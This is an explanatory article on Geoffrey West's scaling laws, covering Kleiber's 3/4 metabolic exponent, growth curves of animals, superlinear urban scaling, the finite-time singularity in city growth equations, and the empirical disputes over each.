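# Geoffrey West on sublinear and superlinear scaling and unbounded growth

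## Scaling in organisms and why their growth stops

Geoffrey West (born 1940) is a British theoretical physicist who worked on particle theory at Stanford and Los Alamos National Laboratory before turning to biology and then to cities. He is a former president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. His best-known argument, set out for general readers in *Scale* (2017), links how a system uses energy to how it grows. Large animals need less energy per gram than small ones, and animals grow quickly at first, then slow down and stop. Cities produce more per inhabitant as they get larger, and West argues that, under the same kind of equation, this lets them grow without limit, at a percentage rate that keeps rising. In the equation, such growth becomes infinite at a definite date, which only a major innovation can postpone.

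The mathematics comes from the work on animals, so that is the place to begin.

### Power laws and the arithmetic of doubling

Many properties of animals and cities roughly follow a power law:

Y = Y0 × N^β

Here N is the size of the system (an animal's mass, a city's population), Y is the quantity of interest, Y0 is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log Y = log Y0 + β log N, a straight line with slope β, so researchers estimate β by plotting both quantities on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope. If β is 1, Y grows in proportion to size. If β is below 1, the scaling is sublinear, and Y per unit of size falls as size rises. If β is above 1, the scaling is superlinear, and Y per unit of size rises with size.

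If a quantity Y scales with size to the power β, doubling the size multiplies Y by 2^β. For metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses per unit of time, the exponent is usually about 0.75. At that value, an animal twice as heavy uses 68% more energy, or 16% less per gram. An exponent of 1.15, typical in West's work on cities, multiplies output by 2.22 when the population doubles, which is 11% more per person. Popular accounts often treat the gap between the exponent and 1 as a percentage, giving a "25%" saving and a "15%" gain. These figures are imprecise, since a 25% saving per doubling would need an exponent of about 0.58, and a 15% gain would need about 1.20.

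Small differences per doubling of body mass compound over the range of animal sizes. With an exponent of 0.75, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another has a metabolic rate only 1,000 times higher, so each gram of its body uses energy at a tenth of the rate.

### Kleiber's law and the network that might explain it

Physiologists first expected an exponent of 2/3. *Demystifying the West, Brown & Enquist model of the allometry of metabolism* (Etienne, Apol and Olff, 2006) traces the argument to Max Rubner in 1883. An animal at a steady temperature must lose heat as fast as it produces it, and it loses heat through its surface. Surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume, so metabolic rate should too.

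In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber plotted the resting metabolic rates of 13 kinds of animal against their mass and found a slope of 0.74, which Kleiber's law rounds to 3/4. West and Brown (2005), in *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology from genomes to ecosystems*, point out that later researchers reported similar slopes in cold-blooded animals, plants and microbes. Rubner's argument does not explain why cold-blooded animals would follow any such law, because they do not have to shed heat to hold a steady temperature.

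West and two ecologists, James Brown and Brian Enquist, proposed an explanation in 1997. They argued that metabolism is limited by the branching network of vessels that carries oxygen and nutrients to the cells. They assumed that the network reaches every part of the body, that its end units, the capillaries, are the same size in a mouse and a whale, and that natural selection has minimized the work of pumping. The exponent then follows in four steps for a network in which every vessel splits into n smaller ones.

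1. **Lengths.** A vessel of length l supplies a region of tissue with a volume of roughly l³. The vessels at each level of branching must together supply the same body, so when their number rises n times, l³ must fall n times. Each branch is therefore n^(−1/3) times as long as its parent.
2. **Radii.** Blood moves through the large arteries as a pulse, and a badly matched junction reflects part of the pulse back towards the heart and wastes effort. The reflection disappears when the branches have the same total cross-section as their parent. Each branch must then have n^(−1/2) times the parent's radius.
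3. **Blood volume.** Let n be 2 and work back from the capillaries to the aorta. At every level the number of vessels halves, the cross-section of each doubles and its length rises 1.26 times, so each level holds 26% more blood than the level below it. The large vessels dominate the sum. For a network with C capillaries, the total volume grows as C × C^(1/3), or C^(4/3).
4. **Metabolic rate.** Blood volume is proportional to body mass M, both in the theory and in measurements. If M grows as C^(4/3), then C grows as M^(3/4). Every capillary delivers the same flow, so metabolic rate also grows as M^(3/4).

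A bigger animal needs longer blood vessels, which hold more blood for each capillary they feed, so the number of capillaries grows more slowly than the animal's mass. The 3 in the exponent 3/4 comes from the three dimensions of space; in d dimensions, the same reasoning gives d/(d + 1).

Much of the theory's appeal is that it yields more than one number. For example, it implies that heart rate falls as M^(−1/4). West and Brown report a measured exponent of −0.251 for mammals at rest, with an error range that excludes −1/3.

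When Etienne and colleagues rebuilt the derivation from six explicit assumptions, they found that some of the original requirements were unnecessary, such as having the same branching ratios at every level. But they judged the rule for lengths the most questionable part. If l³ measured the volume of tissue that a vessel supplies, capillaries of fixed length would each supply a fixed volume, and the total volume supplied would grow only as M^(3/4), whereas a body's volume grows as M. They kept the rule as a geometrical property of the network but admitted that theoretical support for it was scarce.

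### From metabolic rate to a growth curve

West, Brown and Enquist (2001), in *A general model for ontogenetic growth*, applied the law to a single animal as it develops. The animal's energy has two uses in the model: it maintains the existing cells, and what is left over builds new ones. Metabolic rate therefore equals the number of cells times the upkeep of each, plus the energy needed to make a cell times the number of new cells per unit of time. If metabolic rate is B0 × m^(3/4), where m is the animal's mass at a given age, this rearranges to

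dm/dt = a m^(3/4) − b m

The first term represents supply and the second represents upkeep. In *Modelling universality and scaling*, West, Enquist and Brown (2002) define a as B0 times the mass of a cell, divided by the energy needed to create a cell. They define b as the energy a cell uses per unit of time, divided by the energy needed to create one. Biologists can in principle measure all of these quantities without weighing a growing animal.

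A young animal has more energy than it needs for upkeep, but each time its mass doubles, supply rises by only 68% while upkeep rises by 100%. Growth stops when the supply term, a m^(3/4), equals the upkeep term, b m, which gives a final mass of M = (a/b)^4. At mass m, the share of energy that goes into growth is 1 − (m/M)^(1/4). This share is half when the animal is at a sixteenth of its final mass, and 16% when it is at half. Mass follows an S-shaped curve over time, steepest at about a third of the final mass. The energy needed to make a cell cancels out of a/b, so it affects how fast the animal grows but not its final mass.

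West and his co-authors compared the model with growth records for 13 kinds of animal: cow, pig, rabbit, guinea pig, rat, shrew, chicken, robin, heron, cod, salmon, guppy and shrimp. When they rescaled mass and time according to the equation, the data for all 13 lay close to a single curve.

### The dispute over 3/4

Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, challenged both the evidence for the 3/4 exponent and its derivation. They reanalysed the classic data sets to test whether the older value of 2/3 could be ruled out. The exponent was 0.668 for 357 species of mammal lighter than 10 kg and 0.664 for 398 species of bird. Both results are compatible with 2/3 and rule out 3/4. Across all 391 mammal species in the larger set, the exponent was 0.710, which fits neither value. In Kleiber's own data, it was 0.667 for the five animals below 10 kg and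 0.754 for the eight above. Dodds and colleagues also argued that the 1997 equations for pulsing blood, taken literally, give vessel walls a negative thickness, and that reasonable corrections lead to an exponent of 6/7.

West and Brown replied that their critics had minimised the wrong quantity. The critics' calculation included terms that dissipate no energy and left out the energy that pulses lose by reflection at junctions, the term that produces the rule for radii. They cited a survey of many separate studies across animals and plants in which the exponents averaged 0.749 ± 0.007. They also argued that an exponent of 2/3 is hard to reconcile with the heart's output. Heart rate falls as M^(−1/4) and the volume of each beat grows as M, so output grows as M^(3/4), and it would be odd for metabolic rate to scale differently from the blood flow that supports it. They added that their own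 theory predicted a departure from 3/4 in small mammals.

Later evidence has weakened that last defence. In *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010) analysed 637 species of mammal and found that the points do not lie on a straight line. With a correction for body temperature, the slope rises from 0.57 in the smallest mammals to 0.87 in the largest. The 1997 model predicts a bend in the opposite direction, with a slope that is nearer to 1 in small animals, where viscous drag dominates the flow, and falls towards 3/4 in large ones. Savage had written papers with West, and the group kept the network idea. They showed that the model bends the right way if the change from pulsing to smooth flow happens a fixed fraction of the way down the network, instead of a fixed number of branchings above the capillaries. They left open whether this happens in real arteries.

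The bend is slight, and including it raises the share of variation that the fit explains from 95.8% to 96.1%. But it explains much of the old disagreement over the slope, because a straight line fitted to curved data will have a slope near 2/3 if the sample is mostly small animals and nearer 3/4 if it includes many large ones. It may not explain all of the disagreement, since *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* (2013), a study of energy use in free-living animals, found a slope close to 2/3 for mammals over a similarly wide range of masses. The curve also has more than one possible cause. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2018) fits the data for the same 637 species equally well without assuming a network, by adding a term proportional to mass to a heat-loss term that grows as M^(2/3).

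Recent work has not settled the matter. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, examined 174 species of cold-blooded animal and found an exponent of 0.768 across species. The typical exponent within a species was 0.816 for fish and 0.722 for annelid worms, so they interpret 0.768 as an average over differing groups and warn against treating it as a universal constant. Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, derives the 3/4 exponent from the physics of pulse waves and argues that the 1997 derivation fails under its own geometric assumptions. In Marchesi's version, the exponent rises to about 0.9 in small mammals, which is hard to reconcile with the shallow slope that Kolokotrones and colleagues measured there. A review by Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), *Physical Approaches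 to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, still describes both the physical basis of Kleiber's law and its statistical validity as contested.

### What bounded growth needs

The exact exponent matters less for growth than one might think. In *Scaling and universality in ontogenetic growth*, Banavar, Damuth and colleagues (2002) took the records for the cow, the hen and the guppy and replaced 3/4 in the growth equation with 2/3. The new curves fitted just as well, even though the researchers had not adjusted the final masses to improve the fit. They also showed why the single curve for many species is weak evidence for 3/4. For any exponent β below 1, the rescaled mass (m/M)^(1−β) follows the same formula, 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is rescaled time, so the animals would fall on one curve whichever exponent was correct.

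West and colleagues answered that most growth equations merely describe data, whereas theirs comes from the energy budget of cells, and that they had taken the exponent 3/4 from other measurements and from theory. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it also means that the growth curves don't support 3/4 over 2/3. Krakovská, Stiefel and Hanel (2026), in *Metabolic scaling, von Bertalanffy growth and an exponent equation*, let the share of spare energy that an animal devotes to growth change with age, which makes the same growth curve compatible with quite different metabolic exponents.

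Growth stops because supply rises more slowly with mass than upkeep does. If upkeep is proportional to mass, any supply exponent β below 1 gives a finite final mass, M = (a/b)^(1/(1−β)). Growth also levels off in a model where upkeep is not proportional to mass, with exponents of 2/3 for supply and 3/4 for upkeep. Kleiber's law compares adults of different species, but the equation describes a single animal as it grows, so the exponent within a species is more relevant. Wang and Zhao put it at 0.760 on average, well below 1.

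The exact value of the exponent β matters for predicting how big an animal will get. Raising a/b by 10% increases the final mass by 33% if β is 2/3, by 46% if it is 3/4, and by 159% if it is 0.9. The closer β is to 1, the more a small change in the energy budget alters the final size. At exactly 1 there is no final size, and growth is exponential for as long as supply exceeds upkeep. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who studied this type of equation decades before West, put insects in that class. Their growth ends at metamorphosis, which the equation does not include.

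## How superlinear scaling produces a finite-time singularity

An animal stops growing because its energy supply rises more slowly than its upkeep as it gets bigger. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues applied the same kind of growth equation to cities. They found that wages, patents and other products of social life scale with exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. When the exponent is above 1, the equation has no final size, and its population becomes infinite at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

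### Why output might outpace population

The usual explanation is that people produce wealth and ideas through contact with each other, and that contacts grow faster than population. A population of N contains N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. If everybody dealt with everybody else, contacts would grow almost as N², and β would be close to 2. People don't have time for that many contacts, so the real exponent must be lower. For a rough estimate, Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that each person in the largest city has 10 to 100 times as many productive contacts as a person in the smallest town, which has a ten-millionth of the population. Under that assumption, β is between 1.14 and 1.28.

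In *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, Bettencourt (2013) derived the exponent from geometry instead. Suppose N people move around a city of land area A and interact with whoever is nearby. Each person's contacts then grow with the density, N/A, and the city's total output grows as N²/A. The cost of crossing the city grows roughly in proportion to its diameter, A^(1/2). Bettencourt assumes that even a newcomer on the smallest budget must be able to afford the trip, so the gain from contacts, N/A, has to match the travel cost, A^(1/2). A therefore grows as N^(2/3) and output as N^(4/3).

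An exponent of 4/3 is higher than most measurements. Bettencourt's correction is that people meet in streets and other public spaces, which take up only part of the land. If the network of streets grows just enough to connect each new resident, its area is N times the average distance between neighbours, (A/N)^(1/2), which works out as N^(5/6). Dividing N² by this area gives

Y = Y0 × N^(7/6)

β is about 1.17, so each doubling of population raises output per person by 12%. The model assumes people can reach the whole city. If they stay in their own districts, β falls towards 1 and the advantage of size disappears.

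The model also treats everyone as equally likely to meet anyone. Bettencourt told the physicist Sean Carroll (2026), in the interview *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self Organizing Cities*, that this holds only as an average over the whole city. He also allowed that some of the effect may be sorting, with people of certain dispositions choosing large cities. If big cities are productive partly because they attract productive people, adding residents to a small city will raise its output by less than the exponent implies.

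Phone records can test the first half of the explanation, that people in larger cities have more contacts. In *The scaling of human interactions with city size*, Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2012) used 15 months of mobile calls among 1.6 million people in Portugal and found that total contacts scale with an exponent of 1.12. A resident of Lisbon had about twice as many contacts as a resident of Lixa, a town of 4,000. British landline records gave exponents of 1.08 to 1.14. The result may depend on how city boundaries are drawn. *Wandering in cities* (2015) notes that with boundaries based on how the city functions, the Portuguese contacts are compatible with proportional growth, though this left only nine cities to compare.

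Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data*, estimated an exponent of 1.19 for contacts in Brazil's 100 largest cities and 1.25 for trips. The figure for contacts may be too high because it counts only calls between customers of one operator, which had more users per inhabitant in larger cities. This would make people there seem better connected even if they were not. Alencar and colleagues also leave open whether contact creates wealth or results from it.

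An exponent near 1.17 does not single out Bettencourt's model either. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) had already derived a reasonable range of exponents from a hierarchically organised social network, and a model announced by UC San Diego derives superlinear scaling from population density and good transport.

### The growth equation

The growth equation takes the exponent as given. A city spends its output on keeping its present inhabitants and on adding new ones:

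Y = R N + E dN/dt

Here R is the upkeep of one person per unit of time and E is the cost of adding one person. Replacing Y with Y0 × N^β and rearranging gives

dN/dt = (Y0/E) N^β − (R/E) N

This is the organism equation with people in place of mass. The substitution z = N^(1−β) turns it into a linear equation, and for any β other than 1 the solution is

N(t) = [Y0/R + (N(0)^(1−β) − Y0/R) × e^(−(1−β)Rt/E)]^(1/(1−β))

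If β is below 1, the population settles at a finite size, as an animal's mass does. If β is 1, the solution is N(0) × e^((Y0−R)t/E), which is exponential growth as long as Y0 exceeds R.

If β is above 1, the exponential term grows with time, and the outer power, 1/(1−β), is negative. When output exceeds upkeep at the start, the quantity in square brackets shrinks, and when it reaches zero the population is infinite. This happens at

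t_c = E/((β − 1)R) × ln[1/(1 − (R/Y0) N(0)^(1−β))]

The logarithm exists only if (R/Y0) N(0)^(1−β) is less than 1, which means that the starting population must satisfy

N(0) > (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1))

This is the condition that output exceeds upkeep, Y0 N^β > R N, solved for N. Below the threshold the city cannot support its inhabitants and shrinks. Because the scaling is superlinear, output per person then falls further, and the population collapses towards zero. (The main text of the 2007 paper at one point prints this inequality the wrong way round; the supplement has it right.) An animal grows towards the size at which output equals upkeep and stays there, whereas a city above that size keeps growing and one below it keeps shrinking.

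This example assumes that E/R is 20 years, so adding a person takes as many resources as maintaining one for 20 years, and that initial output is twice what maintenance requires. The surplus supports initial growth of 5% a year for any β. The table gives the population as a multiple of its starting value.

| Time | β = 0.75 | β = 1 | β = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 40 years | 3.8 | 7.4 | 18 |
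| 60 years | 5.4 | 20 | 270 |
| 80 years | 7.1 | 55 | 100,000 |
| In the long run | stops at 16 | 5% a year for ever | infinite after 92 years |

For the first 20 years the three cities look much alike. But if the third starts with a million people, it passes the world's present population after about 74 years, 18 years before the singularity. The equation must therefore stop applying to the city well before t_c.

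### Resets and the shrinking intervals

Bettencourt and colleagues also conclude that "the singularity is never reached", because resources run short. In their account, a city whose conditions stay the same stagnates and then collapses. A major innovation can prevent this through a reset, which changes the parameters of the equation and starts a new cycle of growth with its own singularity. *From Cells to Cities Part 3* (2018), a blogger's summary of West's argument, gives coal, iron and computers as examples of such innovations.

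The collapse happens only if something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy or food, lowers Y0 or raises R enough for upkeep to overtake output. The equation alone doesn't produce it in the example, because the city starts with about a hundred times the threshold population and growth carries it further above the threshold.

Suppose a shortage halts the city at ten times its starting population, and an innovation then restores the old values of Y0, R and E. Output per person is now 41% higher than at the start because the city is larger, so growth resumes at 9% a year instead of 5%. The time to the singularity is 58 years instead of 92. After a similar halt at a hundred times the starting population, it would be 38 years. When the surplus is large, the interval shrinks as N(0)^(1−β), which is why West argues that innovations must come faster and faster for growth to continue.

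The argument depends on the parameters returning to roughly their old values each time. The singularity date depends on population only through the ratio of output to upkeep at the start of the cycle. If each innovation brought that ratio back to 2 and left E/R at 20 years, every cycle would last 92 years, however large the city had become. That could happen if the cost of living rose along with productivity. An innovation that only made people more productive would bring the singularity closer. If output started at three times upkeep instead of twice, the cycle would last 54 years instead of 92. Bettencourt and colleagues say that each cycle has new parameters, but their rule for the shrinking intervals leaves out any change in them.

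The equation does imply that if β stays above 1 and output exceeds upkeep, something has to change before t_c. But it has no term for innovation, so we cannot use it to predict whether an innovation will arrive in time, or whether the pace of innovation can rise without limit. West doubts that it can. At a conference reported by the Santa Fe Institute, he said that people would eventually need the equivalent of "an industrial revolution every year", and that this was obviously not sustainable. Speaking to the podcaster Nate Hagens, he called the end point a "socioeconomic heart attack".

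### How firm the date is

Bettencourt and colleagues estimated t_c at about 50 years for a city of one million. They took E/R to be 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to reach productive maturity, and used an approximation for large populations:

t_c ≈ E/((β − 1)R) × N(0)^(1−β)

The 50-year figure holds only if β is 1.1. The same formula gives 17 years at 1.15 and 6 years at 1.2, the value the paper's abstract calls typical of wealth and innovation. The measured exponents are not precise enough to choose between these figures.

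The approximation also relies on an unstated assumption. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) gives a version with Y0 in place of R. The two versions agree only if Y0 equals R, which means that a settlement of one person would exactly cover its own upkeep. A city of a million would then produce four times its upkeep if β is 1.1, and nearly 16 times if β is 1.2. It would already be growing at 15% a year in the first case and 74% in the second, according to the growth equation.

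It seems better to start from a plausible growth rate. If a city initially grows at 5% a year and E/R is still 20 years, the singularity comes after 139 years for β = 1.1, 92 years for β = 1.15 and 69 years for β = 1.2. The date is then less sensitive to the exponent, but it depends heavily on the initial growth rate. At 2% a year and β = 1.15, the singularity comes after 167 years.

### The assumptions behind the equation

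All these dates assume that a city turns its entire surplus into more people, but it could spend the surplus on higher living standards instead. *A Generalized Population Dynamics Model of a City* (Tan, 2016) interprets the link between surplus and population growth as migration, with surplus wealth creating jobs that attract people from elsewhere. Births alone can produce at most exponential growth, so faster-than-exponential growth can last only while there are enough people elsewhere to attract. Migration also undermines the figure of 20 years for E/R, because a city does not pay to raise the adults who move there.

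Upkeep per person may not be constant either. In the interview with Carroll, Bettencourt said that people in larger cities earn more but also spend more, so they roughly break even on money alone. In his 2013 model, the energy lost moving people and goods grows with the same exponent as output, 7/6. If all upkeep grew as fast as output, the city in the worked example would still reach a singularity, but after 133 years instead of 92. The supplement to the 2007 paper shows that if upkeep grew faster than output, the population would settle at a finite size instead of reaching a singularity, even with superlinear output (β above 1).

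The equation also holds Y0, R, E and β fixed between resets. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn acknowledge that real cities have a more complex cost structure and that changes in Y0 over time cannot be ignored. The singularity depends on output per person rising as a power of population. If it rose with the logarithm of population instead, population would still grow faster than exponentially but would never become infinite. The β in these calculations is a cross-sectional exponent, found by comparing many cities at one date, but the equation requires an exponent that describes how a single city's output changes as it grows.

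Finally, the power law has to hold at every size, with enough resources to support it. Tan expects competition for resources, or a glut of whatever the city makes, to flatten the output curve until it meets the upkeep line again. The population would then stop at a stable size, which the city could exceed by moving into new industries. If demand for its products fell far enough, the stable size could disappear and the population would drop. Tan's example is Detroit, where the car industry drove growth from about 286,000 people in 1900 to 1.85 million in 1950. By 2010, the population had fallen to 714,000.

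## What city data show at one date and over time

Most published exponents for cities are cross-sectional. Longitudinal exponents, which come from following one city through time, are scarcer because they require long records.

### Many cities in one year

For their 2007 paper, Bettencourt and colleagues collected statistics on whole national systems of cities, mostly in the United States, with some from China and Europe. They treated a city as a labour market, meaning an urban core together with the surrounding districts that send many commuters into it. Some of the exponents they estimated from city totals were:

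| Quantity | Place and year | Cities | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.27 | 1.25 to 1.29 |
| GDP | EU, 1999–2003 | 196 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.46 |
| GDP | China, 2002 | 295 | 1.15 | 1.06 to 1.23 |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 361 | 1.12 | 1.09 to 1.13 |
| Total housing | US, 1990 | 316 | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 380 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

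Housing and jobs grow in proportion to population, and infrastructure grows more slowly. The products of social contact, including harms as well as wealth, grow faster than population. The exponent for serious crime in US cities was 1.16.

The Y in the growth equation has to cover upkeep and growth, so wages or GDP could be used for it but patents could not. But the intervals for GDP are wide. In the earlier worked example, where output starts at twice upkeep, the Chinese interval alone gives a singularity anywhere from 60 to 231 years away.

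The exponent also depends on how money is measured. In their 2013 paper, Bettencourt and colleagues report an exponent of 1.12 for net earnings in US cities but only 1.06 to 1.07 for personal income, which includes government transfers from richer, larger cities to poorer, smaller ones. They regard earnings as the better measure of a city's own performance. But if residents' spending funds growth, income is arguably the right choice, and using it moves the singularity in the example to about 200 years or more.

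Bettencourt told Carroll in 2026 that exponents about one-sixth above or below 1 appear in almost every country his group has measured, including Brazil and South Africa. He said the pattern also holds for the settlements of pre-Columbian Mexico, where the researchers used monument building as a stand-in for economic output. But Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2020), in *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities*, found a lower average exponent of 1.04 for the GDP of about 5,500 Brazilian cities between 1998 and 2014. Most of their cities are single municipalities that include rural land, which may explain part of the gap.

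### Boundaries and fitting

The exponent also depends on how a city's boundaries are drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) mapped the cities of England and Wales in thousands of ways by varying the thresholds for population density and the share of people who commute. Most of the indicators they examined grew in proportion to population, whichever map they used. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) tested income, again with varying boundaries, and could not reject an exponent of 1.

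Bettencourt and his co-authors argued in 2013 that badly drawn boundaries tend to hide superlinear scaling. Suppose the true exponent is 1.15 and a statistical office merges two separate cities of a million people each. A single city of two million would produce 11% more than the two combined, so the merged unit looks unproductive for its size and pulls the estimated exponent towards 1. Splitting a city can move the estimate in either direction, for example when income is counted in the suburb where people live rather than the centre where they earn it.

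This is a good reason to distrust exponents based on administrative units. It is less convincing as an answer to Arcaute and colleagues, because many of their maps used commuting, the criterion Bettencourt favours. In the interview with Carroll, he offered a different explanation, that the exponent is somewhat lower and more uncertain in countries with few large cities and a single dominant one, such as the UK with London. That may be right, but many countries have a dominant capital, so the exception covers much of the world.

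The statistical method also matters. A standard fit gives a small town the same weight as a far more populous capital, and a different assumption about the scatter around the line changes those weights. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) applied five statistical models to 15 data sets. They found that both the estimate of β and the evidence that it differs from 1 depended crucially on how the model treated the scatter and on a few cities being vastly larger than the rest.

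### How much does size explain?

In the 2007 data, population accounts for 96% of the variation in total wages among US cities. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, showed that such figures are high mainly because totals rise with population. A city with ten times as many people will have roughly ten times the output, whether or not size makes anyone more productive. Shalizi calculated that if output per person were unrelated to population, population would still account for 94% of the variation in total output among 366 US metropolitan areas, compared with the actual figure of 96%.

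The power law accounted for only 24% of the variation in output per person, which is the more revealing measure. Its typical error was about 26%, compared with 30% for a guess that ignored population. Shalizi's estimate of the exponent was still above 1, at 1.12, with an interval of 1.10 to 1.15. Larger US cities are more productive on average, but size is a poor guide to any particular city's productivity.

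Other curves did about as well. A logarithmic curve, on which output per person keeps rising but more and more slowly, accounted for 23% of the variation, and a logistic curve, on which it levels off in the largest cities, accounted for 26%. Shalizi then generated artificial cities from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to their total output. The typical exponent was again 1.12 and the fit was again 96%, so the original plot would look the same even if output per person eventually stopped rising.

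Shalizi's explanation is an older idea from economic geography, the "hierarchy of central places". A specialist such as a surgeon needs a large pool of customers, so specialists gather in large cities and serve the smaller places around them. In the 133 metropolitan areas with complete data, Shalizi adjusted for how much output came from four industries: information and communications, finance, professional services and company management. The remaining effect of population on output per person was indistinguishable from zero.

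Size may still matter despite this result. If a large population allows specialists to make a living, then adjusting for their industries removes part of the effect of size. But the result does change what to expect from growth. A city that owes its productivity to its rank among other cities gains when it overtakes them, and cities can't all move up the hierarchy at once.

### A logarithm instead of a power

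The logarithmic curve that Bettencourt and colleagues considered in their reply is

Y = C × N × ln(N/N_m)

where C and N_m are constants. Output falls to zero in a town of N_m people and is negative in anything smaller. For US personal income, N_m is about one person, which does no harm. For US patents it is about 200 people, for income in Japan 257 and for murders in Brazil 14,454. Small Brazilian towns do have murders, and a power law fitted only to the metropolitan areas predicted their number reasonably well. Bettencourt and his co-authors therefore prefer the power law, while accepting that the logarithm often fits large cities equally well.

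They also worked out what the logarithm does to growth. With the cost of adding a person absorbed into the constants, the growth equation becomes

dN/dt = C N ln(N/N_m) − B N

where B stands for upkeep. Dividing both sides by N leaves the rate of change of ln N on the left and a linear function of ln N on the right. So ln N grows exponentially as long as output exceeds upkeep, and the population grows as an exponential of an exponential:

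N(t) = N_m × exp[B/C + (ln(N(0)/N_m) − B/C) × e^(Ct)]

The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but the population is finite at every date. There is no finite-time singularity.

Bettencourt and colleagues concede this, and add that the two paths are very hard to tell apart until the power-law city is close to its singularity. In the worked example, the city with β = 1.15 starts at 5% growth and becomes infinite after 92 years. It reaches ten times its starting population after 34 years and a hundred times after 54. A logarithmic city with the same initial output per person and the same initial response to size reaches those sizes after 35 and 58 years, and has grown about 20,000-fold by the year the first becomes infinite. No real city could follow either path that far, so we cannot tell from population records which curve is right.

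A singularity depends on what happens in cities larger than any that has ever existed, so the objection about small towns has little bearing on it. The objection also does not apply to the logistic curve, which gives small towns a positive output. If output per person levels off above upkeep, as it does on that curve, growth eventually becomes only exponential.

### New York and the trouble with one city

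The 2007 paper includes one test over time. Bettencourt and colleagues plotted New York City's population growth rate and identified several periods in which the rate was rising, separated by brief slowdowns. They estimated a singularity date for each period and found that the time to the singularity shortened as the starting population increased. The growth equation fitted this pattern with β = 1.09, at the lower edge of the interval for US wages.

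The record is consistent with the theory of resets but supports it only weakly. At this exponent, the equation implies that cycles shorten only slightly as a city grows. When the surplus is large, a city that starts a cycle with ten times the population has a cycle 19% shorter. A handful of periods from one city is hardly enough to measure such a small effect, especially when the researchers had to decide where each period began and ended. New York is also one of the most successful cities in history, so its record doesn't show what usually happens. The test also used only population, and waves of immigration would make the growth rate rise and fall whatever was happening to output per person.

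### Following many cities

A better test is to follow many cities over time and measure output or land as well as population. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) did this in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* and concluded that a scaling exponent fitted across cities at one date generally does not describe how any individual city changes over time.

They use the formula for the slope of a fitted line to show that the cross-sectional exponent equals the average longitudinal exponent plus two corrections. One depends on whether larger cities start with higher or lower levels of the quantity, and the other on whether larger cities follow steeper or shallower paths. The equality holds for any data because it follows from algebra, but the size of the corrections depends on the data.

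The exponent found by comparing cities at one date can differ from the longitudinal exponent, which tracks each city over time. For example, a town of 100,000 people might use 300 square metres of land per resident, and a city of a million might use 150. If each keeps its own figure as it grows, its area rises in proportion to its population and the longitudinal exponent is 1. But the city has ten times the town's population on only five times the land, so comparing the two at one date gives an exponent of about 0.7.

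Marquis and Barthelemy found something similar in 19 real cities. The cross-sectional exponent for built-up area was between 0.5 and 0.7, which suggests that cities become denser as they grow. Yet each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its population. In some cities there was a break in this relationship, after which the city usually added less land per new resident. The sample is small, but the result is directly relevant to Bettencourt's geometric model, in which larger cities produce more because they are denser. If a city keeps the same density as it grows, the model predicts no additional contacts for its residents and no gain in output per person.

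The gap between the cross-sectional and longitudinal exponents is much larger for wages. In 363 US metropolitan areas between 1969 and 2015, the cross-sectional exponent barely changed from year to year and was 1.13 in 2006. The average longitudinal exponent, estimated over windows of about five years, was between 4 and 5. The cross-sectional exponent can be stable even when cities don't share a common path. For delays from traffic congestion in 101 US cities, it stayed between 1.31 and 1.39 from 1982 to 2014, although individual cities followed very different paths.

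### The reply

An exponent of 4.5 cannot be the effect of city size. It would mean that doubling a city's population multiplies its total wages by about 23. Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*, had already explained where such numbers come from. Wages rise over the years for reasons unrelated to the size of any one city, such as new technology, and a longitudinal exponent attributes all of that rise to population growth. In the simplest case, it is roughly

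longitudinal exponent = cross-sectional exponent + (growth rate of Y0) / (growth rate of the city's population)

Suppose economy-wide changes raise wages per person by 3.5% a year. The longitudinal exponent is then 1.13 + 3.5, or about 4.6, for a city whose population grows by 1% a year. The exponent is about 36 if the population grows by 0.1%, and it increases without limit as population growth approaches zero. Bettencourt and his co-authors conclude that cross-sectional exponents are the safer measure of size effects. *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling* (2020), a news release from the Santa Fe Institute, presents their framework as a way to study separately how an economy changes with time and with population.

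Marquis and Barthelemy report that the average longitudinal exponent for wages closely matched the cross-sectional one only immediately after the 2008 financial crisis. This supports the account, because the formula implies such a match if wage growth across the economy had stalled.

They accept the mathematics of the 2020 paper but call the equivalence between the two kinds of exponent "purely formal", because the two coincide only when there is no economy-wide growth, the cross-sectional exponent is constant and other deviations are negligible. They also object that the paper derives each city's history from the comparison across cities, whereas they consider the histories more fundamental. Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman (2025), in *Urban scaling theory*, defend the research programme in general terms and attribute some of the questions about it to misunderstandings of its nature and purpose.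 The two sides largely agree on the point that matters for the growth equation, which is that in a growing economy you cannot predict how a city's output will change over time from the cross-sectional exponent.

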